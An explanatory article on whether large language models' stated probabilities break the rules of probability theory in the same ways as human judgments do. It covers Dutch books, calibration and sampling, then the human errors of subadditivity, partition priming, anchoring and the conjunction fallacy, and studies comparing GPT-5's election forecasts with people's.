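# Do language models show human-like incoherence when they state probabilities?

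## What makes a set of stated probabilities incoherent?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually include a number in their written reply when asked how likely it is to rain tomorrow or how sure they are of a date they have just given. That number is a stated probability, which research papers often call "verbalized confidence". People use these numbers to make decisions, and some software acts on them without human review.

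A set of stated probabilities is incoherent if it breaks a rule of probability theory, usually because two or more of the probabilities contradict each other. A coherent set can still be inaccurate. Psychologists have known for decades that people's stated probabilities break the rules in regular ways. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might break the rules in the same ways, though they might also do so in different ways or hardly at all.

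### A bet that cannot win

Suppose one of two candidates must win an election, and a model gives each a 60% chance. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses almost the same example, with the two main American parties. We can treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if that candidate wins. Someone who buys both tickets pays $1.20 and collects $1, losing 20 cents whoever wins. If the model had instead given each candidate 40%, someone who sold both tickets would lose 20 cents, taking in 80 cents and paying out $1.

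Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the theorem that if a set of prices breaks the rules of probability, some combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. By the same theorem, no such combination exists if the prices obey the rules, at least with sensible limits on what counts as a bet. The term "coherent" comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who used it for degrees of belief that nobody can exploit in this way.

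A set of bets that guarantees a loss is more useful for detecting incoherence than as a reason to avoid it. The sure loss shows that the stated probabilities assign two different values to the same thing. However, people can refuse to bet, and they would be sure to gain if the bookmaker took the other side of every bet. A language model has no money to lose. Incoherence can also make software act inconsistently. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that states a 0.7 probability that a claim has support and, when asked the reverse question, a 0.6 probability that it lacks support. Software that acts on any probability above one half will then do opposite things depending on how the question is phrased.

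The size of the sure loss can measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, and computed the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In one especially incoherent set of answers, two neighbouring ranges got 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but the two ranges taken together got 0.8167. A bettor who buys both parts and sells the whole, with a third of a dollar on each, makes about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. The same figure is how far the probabilities have to move to become coherent, since raising each part by about 0.011 and lowering the whole by the same amount makes them add up. In the election example, the guaranteed profit is 10 cents per dollar staked, and each 60% has to move 10 percentage points,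 to 50%.

### The rules

Six rules cover nearly everything researchers have tested on models. The examples below use a football match that can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, on a day when it may rain.

1. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, and something certain gets 1. The home win gets 0.5.
2. If two events exclude each other, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities (additivity). With 0.2 for a draw and 0.3 for an away win, "a draw or an away win" gets 0.5, and the three results together get 1.
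3. An event and its negation sum to 1 (binary complementarity). With 0.2 for a draw, "no draw" gets 0.8.
4. "A and B" gets no more than the less likely of the two, and no less than their sum minus 1 (or 0, if that is negative). With 0.5 for a home win and 0.6 for rain, "a home win and rain" lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
5. "A or B" gets at least as much as the likelier of the two, and no more than their sum or 1, whichever is smaller. "A home win or rain" lies between 0.6 and 1. The exact value follows from the "and": P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so 0.24 for both gives 0.86 for at least one.
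6. The probability of an event is its probability in each possible case, weighted by how likely the case is: P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z). If the home side wins with probability 0.4 in rain and 0.65 in the dry, its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.5. This is the law of total probability.

Other requirements follow from these. For instance, an event can't be more likely than something it implies, and two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability.

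Rule 6 is the most demanding because it requires a direct answer to be consistent with the probabilities from which it could be calculated. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests models on this rule using small sets of records. For example, an item might contain a news source's past reports and its report on a new claim. The model has to give the probability that the claim is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true if the source is careful and if it is careless. The direct probability of the claim should equal the average of the two conditional ones, weighted by the probabilities that the source is careful and careless.

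### Coherent, calibrated, accurate

These rules don't depend on what actually happens, but accuracy and calibration do. Accuracy is how close the probabilities are to the outcomes. It is often measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency with which claims are true. Of the claims that a calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% are true.

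Probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a probability of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. These add up to 1, but both are wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No one could construct a Dutch book against this forecaster. Coherent forecasts can also be useless, as when a forecaster always assigns a probability of one third to each of three possible labels. Perfectly accurate probabilities are always coherent, however, and for any incoherent set there is a coherent set closer to the true frequencies.

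A model can be perfectly calibrated without being coherent. Suppose it forecasts 200 elections with two candidates each. In the first hundred, it gives both candidates 60%, and one of them wins each race. In the second hundred, it gives one candidate 60% and the other 20%, and the candidate with 60% wins 80 times. Across all the elections, the model has given 300 candidates a 60% chance, and 180 of them won, or 60%. It has given 100 candidates a 20% chance, and 20 of them won. The model is perfectly calibrated, but none of its 200 pairs of probabilities adds up to 100%. Half add up to 120% and half to 80%, so the errors cancel on average.

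The cancelling matters because calibration would also suffer if every pair added up to 120%, as only one candidate can win each race. Li and colleagues make the same point about real data: a bias shared by all the answers shows up in both kinds of test, but contradictions that differ from case to case may not show up in a calibration score.

Calibration also depends on which questions go into the average. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes a model whose confidence in every answer equals its overall rate of correct answers. Its calibration error on that set of questions is zero, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust. On just the questions it got wrong, the same confidence is badly calibrated.

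### How a model comes to write "70%"

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The program running the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This picking is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it selects less probable tokens. Near 0, the program almost always picks the most probable token. At 1, it picks each token with the probability the model computed, and higher settings make the probabilities more equal.

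Suppose the text has reached "The probability is" and the model assigns 0.5 to the token "70", 0.3 to "65" and 0.2 to "60". At temperature 0 the model always answers 70%, but at temperature 1 it answers 65% in about three runs out of ten.

The example contains two kinds of probability. The 70% is about the event, while the 0.5 is about the text and is a token probability, the probability that the model's output layer assigns to a token or string of tokens. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) makes the same distinction between a number that a model generates about a claim and the probability of generating it. A third quantity, P(True), is about a claim but is calculated from token probabilities. Researchers ask the model whether the claim is correct, read off the token probabilities of "true" and "false" as the first word of the reply, and divide the probability of "true" by the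 sum of the two. If "true" has a probability of 0.72 and "false" has 0.08, P(True) is 0.9. Some versions use "yes" and "no" instead.

Most current models also write out some reasoning before they answer, often hidden from the user, and the final number depends on that reasoning. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per probability and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 16,900. The model samples each of these tokens, so two runs on the same prompt may reason differently and end at different numbers. Even without sampling, the computation may not repeat exactly. When Li and colleagues reran some questions on the open model Qwen3.8-27B and read the token probabilities directly, about a quarter of the results changed, though only slightly.

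How much a model's stated probabilities change when the same prompt is repeated varies widely. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found an average standard deviation of about 0.1 across four model configurations and four datasets, with a range from 0.04 to 0.17. Andrews and Sarkar found far less variation with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, where 95% of answers were identical in all five runs.

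Random variation in a model's answers can look like incoherence. If a model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100% on average, but each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a single pair will typically miss 100% by about 11 points. A test therefore has to show that the error persists when the question is repeated. To check this, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. For both GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the direct answer differed from the one built up from cases by an average of about 6.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. After a correction for the variation between wordings, about 3 points remained for GLM, which may be chance, and about 7 for Gemini (the corrected figure gives large gaps extra weight, so it can exceed the plain average). Asking several times and averaging the answers would remove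 much of the problem for GLM but not for Gemini.

### One question at a time, or all at once

Researchers can ask a model related questions separately or jointly. In separate questioning, each question goes in its own call, so the model has no access to its other answers. In joint questioning, all the questions go in one call, so the earlier answers are part of the text when the model computes the later ones. If it has written 60% for one of two candidates, it can subtract to get 40% for the other. Joint questioning can therefore produce coherent numbers even if the model would have given quite different ones when asked only the second question.

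Asking a model about related events together can make its probabilities much more coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about 14 events concerning one stock, one call per event, and found that someone betting against its answers could make a guaranteed profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. When they put all 14 in a single call, the profit fell to roughly what rounding alone would produce. Putting just an event and its negation together also made the answers more coherent, while pairing events with looser logical ties made them less coherent. But in Li and colleagues' tests, Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, was exactly as incoherent on negations when ten questions came in one request as when they came in ten separate requests.

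Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, suggest that a clash between separate answers may sometimes not be an error. A model that knows nothing about a man named Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in another call, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Each prompt mentions a different year, and the mention is itself weak evidence, because people may ask about true claims more often than false ones. The two numbers therefore rest on different information. This seems a fair defence of a small rise in each number, but a weaker one of a total of 120%, and it doesn't help a user who has to act on both numbers. The argument is weaker still when every prompt lists all the possibilities, as Li and colleagues' questions did.

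Separate questioning is the harder test and is closer to ordinary use, where different people ask about different things in separate conversations. Experiments with people usually fall in between, since participants answer many questions in one sitting and remember some of their replies. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, tried to imitate this by letting GPT-5 see only the seven most recent questions and answers.

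### What would count as human-like

Rules 2, 3 and 6 require exact equality, which almost any process that produces numbers one at a time will sometimes miss. Finding that a model is sometimes incoherent, as people are, is therefore very little evidence that its incoherence is human-like. Its errors also need to be in the same direction as people's and follow the same pattern, larger on the questions where people's are larger and absent where people's are absent. If people's probabilities for three exclusive possibilities tend to total 120% and a model's total 80%, both break the additivity rule, but in opposite directions.

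Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same questions about the 2020 US presidential election that 553 people had answered, and compared the pattern of errors as well as the rate. People who often broke the "and" rule were no more likely than others to break the "or" rule (a correlation of 0.03). Across GPT-5's runs, the two kinds of error were almost perfectly correlated (0.97). This suggests a different mechanism, although GPT-5 made so few errors that the researchers are wary of reading much into the result.

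A model can match the human pattern of errors without judging the events at all. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answers 0.5 to every question will deviate from the rules of probability in much the way that people do. For example, P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) should be zero, but it comes to 0.5 when every answer is 0.5, and people's answers also err above zero. It is therefore worth checking that a model's probabilities vary with the event. GPT-5's did. On average, it put Trump 84 points ahead of Biden in Montana and 39 points behind in Michigan.

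## Which errors do people make when they judge probabilities?

Psychologists have documented four errors in enough detail for researchers to look for them in language models. When people judge the parts of an event separately, their probabilities add up to more than the probability they give the whole event. Their answers also depend on how a question divides up the possibilities, and their estimates shift towards a number they have just considered. Finally, they sometimes judge "A and B" to be more likely than A.

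### When the parts outweigh the whole

In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) asked 115 students and staff at Stanford University to judge how likely a college student was to have a particular major, based on one course the student had taken. They told participants that each student was majoring in exactly one of economics, political science, psychology or sociology, so the four probabilities for each course should have added up to 100%. Participants judged all 16 combinations of four courses and four majors. The questions about each course were scattered and each named a different student, so that nothing prompted participants to make the probabilities add up. Only 7 of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less.

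This error is subadditivity: people judge a whole event less likely than the sum of the judgments they give to its separate parts. The best-known explanation is support theory, from Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. On this account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If exactly one of A and B must be true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

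P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A more detailed description of the same event usually has more support. For example, "homicide" unpacks into "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". Koehler and colleagues give two reasons why the longer version may seem more likely. It can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it makes the ones they had already thought of more prominent. Assessing each part on its own should give at least as much support again:

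s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger)

Suppose, for example, that the evidence about a student gives each of the four majors a support of 3. The three majors other than economics have a total support of 9, but "not economics" doesn't name them, so suppose it gets only 6. The judged probability of economics is then 3/(3 + 6), or 33%. The same goes for each of the other majors, so the four probabilities add up to 133%. The probabilities of "economics" and "not economics" still add up to 100%, because they are 3/9 and 6/9.

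The theory therefore predicts subadditivity when there are three or more parts and binary complementarity when there are only two. Experiments have mostly confirmed both predictions. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on how people might produce such judgments, subadditivity increases with the number of parts, and people show none on average when there are only two exhaustive possibilities. This pattern is more specific than a habit of giving high numbers, which would also make the probabilities of two possibilities add up to more than one.

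Unpacking an event within one question is a different test from adding up the answers to separate questions, and its effect can be much smaller. With the same invented numbers, "not economics" gets 6/9, or 67%. If a single question asks about "political science, psychology or sociology", the list might raise the support from 6 to 7.5, which would make the answer 7.5/10.5, or 71%. If people judge the three majors in separate questions, each gets 33% and the total is 100%, which leaves nothing for economics.

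Unpacking a description can also lower its judged probability. Students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than a description that unpacked it into causes with little support. That contradicts the first inequality above, so a longer description raises the judged probability only if the things it lists seem reasonably likely.

Subadditivity also depends on the evidence. In the experiment with college majors, the totals were larger when the course was statistics or Western civilization, which fit most social sciences, than when it was French literature or modern physics. Koehler and colleagues suggest that the better economics fits, the less carefully people think through what "not economics" includes. Suppose new evidence raises the support for every major from 3 to 4.5, and "not economics" now gets only half of the other three majors' combined support of 13.5. Each major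 then gets 4.5/(4.5 + 6.75), or 40%, and the total rises from 133% to 160%. Under the rules of probability, evidence that favours all the possibilities equally should not change any of the answers.

People's estimates can add up to more than 100% even when they have no reason to take the mention of a possibility as a hint that it is likely. Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The percentages added up to more than 100%, though the digit clearly wasn't a hint. Wang and Stengel-Eskin suggest a similar explanation, based on hints, for language models. The response scale doesn't explain the effect in people either. *Medicine in words and numbers* used three medical cases, each with several possible diagnoses, and found totals above 100% whether people answered in words, in numbers or on a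 scale that combined them. The excess was larger when the list of diagnoses was longer. Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity when people judged how often something happens than when they judged how probable it is.

### One half or one seventh?

*Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) asked people either how likely it was that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week" or how likely it was that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday". Both describe the same event, but the first wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hotter or that it isn't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. People who know nothing about next week's weather may give each possibility the same probability, and so answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second. These equal probabilities are called an ignorance prior, and when the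 answer changes with the set of possibilities, that is called partition dependence.

The seven-day wording can also raise people's estimates, so it doesn't just make any event sound less likely. The researchers tested this by asking how likely it was that the warmest day would fall on a weekday. Counting two possibilities, weekday or weekend, suggests 1/2, while counting seven days suggests 5/7. The average answer was 72% with the seven-day wording and 61% with the other wording.

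The effect also appeared when people had some evidence. In another question, a company was going to offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and participants read part of a recommendation letter for one of them. The median answer was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with wording that suggested a one-in-ten chance.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose that people start from the ignorance prior and then adjust too little for what they know. A simple formula captures this, and *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* builds on a model of the same kind:

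judged = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p

Here n is the number of possibilities, p is the probability the person would give on the evidence alone, and w is the weight on the ignorance prior. Suppose p is 0.20 for Sunday being the hottest day, and w is 0.3. With n = 2, the answer is 0.15 + 0.14 = 0.29. With n = 7, it is about 0.04 + 0.14 = 0.18.

The formula can produce subadditivity too. If someone with the same w answers the two-way question separately for all seven days, each day gets 0.15 from the ignorance prior, and the total is 7 × 0.15 + 0.7 = 1.75. If the wording suggests seven possibilities each time, the total is 1, as it is when there are only two possibilities. So when judgments total more than 100% for many parts but 100% for two, either support or an ignorance prior could be responsible. Fox and Clemen argue that the extra attention people pay to listed events can't fully explain partition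 dependence, and neither can ambiguous categories or a wish to please the experimenter.

Mixing a prior with evidence can be reasonable, and the error is letting the question's wording determine the prior. *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method* (Wakker, 2013) defends a rule from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that mixes the two by treating the prior as extra observations. Suppose Sunday was the hottest day in 7 of the past 35 weeks, and the prior counts as 15 weeks. The prior's weight is then 15/50, or 0.3, and the rule gives the same answers as before, 0.29 for a prior of 1/2 and 0.18 for 1/7. With ten times as many weeks of data, the weight falls to about 0.04, and the gap between the two answers shrinks from 11 percentage points to about 1.5. This fits Fox and Clemen's finding that people show less partition dependence in areas they know more about.

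Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans, updating the sports and stock market questions. The table gives the average answer to each wording and the weight w that would produce the difference.

| Question | Equal share: two-way, longer list | Average answer: two-way, longer list | Implied w |
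|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 31.9%, 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse league of seven teams | 50%, 14% | 27.7%, 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM has the biggest rise of 30 stocks | 50%, 3% | 19.8%, 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 56.8%, 66.9% | 0.47 |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 50%, 10% | 59.9%, 47.5% | 0.31 |

All five differences were in the predicted direction, but the one for IBM could easily be due to chance, and the result for the lacrosse league depends on the statistical test. The effects were mostly smaller than in 2003. The low weights may partly reflect people who ignored the wording. About a third of those who saw the two-way question about Sunday answered within five points of 1/7, presumably because they thought of the seven days without prompting.

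The 2003 experiments also tested whether the wording changed people's choices. Participants could take $10 for certain or bet on one stock out of 30 to win $50. With the two-way wording, 23% took the bet, compared with 11% with the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that is probably due to chance. Some of the original participants played for real money and none of the later ones did, which might explain the different results, but the 2003 result was only just significant.

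Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists it as mixed. The effect on judged probabilities seems real but modest. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* also found the effect when people could give a range, in both the lower and upper probabilities.

### A number from a wheel of fortune

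The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973, published in *Science* in 1974). The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, and it stopped at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

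Anchoring affects estimates of all kinds of quantities, including probabilities. It makes probability judgments incoherent because people give the same event different probabilities after seeing different numbers. If related questions come with different anchors, the answers can also be inconsistent with each other.

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced a way to measure the size of the effect. Their anchoring index is the distance between the two groups' median estimates divided by the distance between the anchors:

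index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. In the United Nations example, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. *What have I just done?* describes another example, in which Jacowitz and Kahneman asked about the length of the Mississippi River with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles. If the median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, the index would be 1,200/1,930, or 0.62.

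The index depends on the choice of anchors as well as on how easily people are swayed. If a high anchor of 20,000 miles raised the median to 3,000, the index would be only 0.14, though the estimates would be more than twice as far apart. To deal with this, Jacowitz and Kahneman first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchor. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so that both were numbers some people would have given anyway.

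Anchoring is one of the more robust findings in this field. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* reviews evidence of it in general knowledge questions, price estimates and legal judgments. The effect persists when people earn money for accuracy and when the anchor is absurd, although moderate anchors seem to have more influence than extreme ones.

However, seeing a number may not be enough to cause anchoring. Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021), in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, ran five experiments with 493 people and found no effect when they showed a number by itself. The number had to come with something that connected it to the quantity in question. *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation* describes one popular explanation of anchoring that fits this result. When people ask themselves whether the answer could equal the anchor,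 they recall facts that would make it so, and those facts then influence their estimate. The original task asked for this comparison first, so a test that only adds an irrelevant number to a question does not reproduce it fairly.

### Linda the bank teller

People sometimes judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. That option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

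Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge probability by resemblance, a shortcut they call representativeness. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. One group of students ranked eight statements about her by probability, and another group ranked them by how closely she resembled the typical member of each category. The two average rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98).

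Critics reply that people may have understood the question differently. Someone who sees the two options side by side could reasonably take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. "And" and "probable" also have everyday meanings that differ from their mathematical ones. Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of the supposed errors in this literature don't violate probability theory. On one view of probability, the theory applies only to frequencies of repeated events, not to a single case like Linda.

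Tversky and Kahneman had already tested several of these possibilities:

- They asked people to rate each statement from 1 to 9, which gives no reason to read "bank teller" as excluding feminists. 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher.
- They added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the statement that Linda is a bank teller. The error rate fell to 57%.
- They dropped the word "probable" and asked which statement people would bet on to win $10. 56% chose the feminist bank teller.

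The lower rates in the last two versions suggest that misreading could explain some of the original result, but these versions could also make the logic easier to see, as Tversky and Kahneman suspect the bets do. The betting result is also hard to reconcile with Gigerenzer's objection, because a bet on the feminist bank teller can win only if a bet on the bank teller wins too, however people interpret "probability".

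Another experiment used rolls of a die instead of descriptions of people. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and participants chose one of several color sequences to bet on, hoping it would appear in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which looks more typical of the die but can't appear unless the shorter sequence does too. Of the participants playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

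Misreading therefore can't fully explain the conjunction fallacy, and representativeness probably can't either. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) reviews experiments in which the fallacy was just as common when people had no stereotype to use, as with questions about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets. It was also as common for combinations such as "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz", where no single person can resemble the whole description. Costello and Watts attribute the errors to random noise in otherwise correct reasoning. A review in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* notes that there is still no generally accepted explanation.

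Many experiments over four decades have replicated the conjunction fallacy, but how often people commit it varies widely. It is most common when one part of the conjunction is unlikely and the other is likely, as in the Linda problem, where the rate can exceed 80%. When both parts are unlikely, Costello and Watts report rates as low as 10%. The Linda problem is close to a worst case because Tversky and Kahneman designed her description to elicit the error. A model that gets the Linda problem right could still make the error on less famous questions, though people get many of those right.

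People make a matching error with "or", judging "A or B" less likely than one of its parts. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that this was very common and that it didn't come from reading "or" as "one or the other but not both". People seemed to be averaging the two parts, which would explain both errors because an average is higher than the less likely part and lower than the likelier one. But if some people average more than others, the same people should make both errors, and the near-zero correlation between the errors in the 2020 election questions is evidence against that.

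### Does expertise help?

Experts make all four errors. Koehler and colleagues cite evidence of subadditivity in physicians and options traders. Men experienced in planning searches for missing people gave a higher probability that someone had left the search area if they had first gone through the ways it could have happened. Fox and Clemen found partition dependence even among leading experts in decision analysis, a field that involves asking other people for probabilities. Anchoring affects experts as well as novices.

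Knowing a subject may not reduce the same errors as knowing the rules of probability. Subject knowledge should reduce partition dependence, because someone with more evidence relies less on an ignorance prior. It may not reduce the conjunction fallacy, because it also gives people a clearer idea of a typical case. Tversky and Kahneman asked internists about a patient with a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across this and four similar problems, an average of 91% ranked the combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom as more probable than the unlikely symptom alone.

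Training in statistics made little difference when the two statements about Linda were in a list of eight. Doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics made the error 85% of the time, compared with 89% for undergraduates with no background in statistics. But when people rated only those two statements, 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates. Training seems to have helped only when students noticed that the rule applied.

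The physicians had understood the task. Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them whether they had taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only symptom or one among others, and 60 said one among others. When the researchers showed another 24 physicians their own answers and explained the problem, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

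## Do models break the rules for "and", "or" and "not"?

The first models that researchers tested in detail broke these rules much as people do. GPT-5 broke them far less often in late 2025, although the test let it see some of its earlier answers. Newer tests replace the famous Linda problem with problems about unfamiliar characters, and they show that some models had learned the Linda example rather than the rule.

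### Sums that should come to zero

Zhu and Griffiths tested four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a large and a small version of Meta's LLaMA 2. They used 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a randomly selected day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about politics, the economy or technology, such as Greece leaving the European Union by 2025. For each pair, the models gave probabilities for each event, for both, for at least one, and for one without the other. The researchers asked each question in a separate call and told the models to answer with only a number, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning first.

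Instead of counting errors, Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into probabilistic identities, which are sums and differences of probabilities that must equal zero if the answers are coherent. Three examples are:

- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0
- P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

The first identity has two plus terms and two minus terms. The second has one more plus term than minus terms, and the third has two more. When people answer such questions, identities like the first average about zero. Those with one extra plus term average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as far above it.

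A simple bias would produce this pattern. Suppose someone has coherent probabilities in mind, but every answer moves a fifth of the way towards 50%:

| Event | Probability in mind | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cold (A) | 50% | 50% |
| Rainy (B) | 40% | 42% |
| Cold and rainy | 25% | 30% |
| Cold and not rainy | 25% | 30% |
| Rainy and not cold | 15% | 22% |
| Cold or rainy | 65% | 62% |

The first identity gives 50 + 42 − 30 − 62 = 0, the second gives 50 + 22 − 62 = 10 points, and the third gives 30 + 22 + 30 − 62 = 20 points. Each answer is four fifths of the probability in mind plus a fixed 10 points. The probabilities in mind are coherent, so they cancel out, which leaves 10 points for each added term that has no subtracted term to offset it.

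All four models' answers followed the human pattern. The larger model in each family came closer to zero on average, but no model was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths explain the pull towards the middle with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler.

They also asked the models each question five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near 0 or 1, as people's answers do. This is weaker evidence of a human-like process, because any answers that average near 0 or 1 have little room to vary on a scale that stops there.

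The identities don't show how often a model commits the conjunction fallacy. In the table, two of the three identities fail, but "cold and rainy" still gets a lower probability than "cold" or "rainy" alone. A uniform pull towards the middle keeps the answers in the same order, so it never makes "A and B" look more likely than A. A model could therefore match people on the identities but rarely make the error they make about Linda. To find out, researchers need to compare the model's answers for "A and B" and for A directly.

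### GPT-5 takes a test designed for people

In *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2025) collected a large set of human answers that allows this comparison. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, they asked 1,451 Americans how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states. Each participant gave 78 probabilities about three states, using a slider from 0 to 100. The first six questions were about single results, such as Biden winning Ohio. The others combined two results with "and", "or" or "if", and every combination appeared again later with its parts reversed.

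Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5 in November 2025. They ran the test 553 times, once for each participant in the simpler version of the human study, and collected 43,134 answers. Each prompt gave the model that participant's age, gender, education and home state. It also repeated the participants' instructions word for word, including a request to give first impressions and to answer as if the election result were unknown.

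The table counts an "and" answer as an error if it is higher than the answer for at least one of its parts, and an "or" answer as an error if it is lower than at least one. The more serious errors are "and" answers above both parts and "or" answers below both.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" errors | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "And" answers above both parts | about 22% | about 0.1% |
| "Or" errors | 57.5% | 18.7% |
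| "Or" answers below both parts | about 23% | about 0.1% |
| Average distance from 100% for the two candidates in one state | 25 points | 0.004 points |
| Average distance from 100% for the four possible results in two states | 125 points | 0.1 points |

The 125 points in the last row are possible only if many people's four answers added up to more than 200%.

The first and third rows include errors of any size, so someone who gives Trump 70% in Ohio and 71% in "Ohio and Missouri" has made an "and" error. GPT-5's errors were mostly small. On average, it gave Trump about 91% in Missouri and 68% in Ohio. If Trump won Ohio, he would almost certainly win Missouri too, so a sensible answer for both states is only slightly below 68%. If GPT-5's answers vary by a few points, its answer for both states will sometimes exceed its answer for Ohio but will almost never reach 91%. Small random variation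 could therefore explain why the model made so many errors involving one part and so few involving both.

Imannezhad and colleagues disagree, taking the narrow spread of GPT-5's error scores across runs as a sign that its errors don't come from noise. But each run's score averages many answers, so a little noise would also produce small scores that differ little from run to run.

They also emphasize that GPT-5's "and" and "or" errors are almost perfectly correlated, unlike people's, and suggest that a single mechanism causes both. They compare it to an early "quantum" theory of human judgment, which allows errors involving one of the two combined statements but not both.

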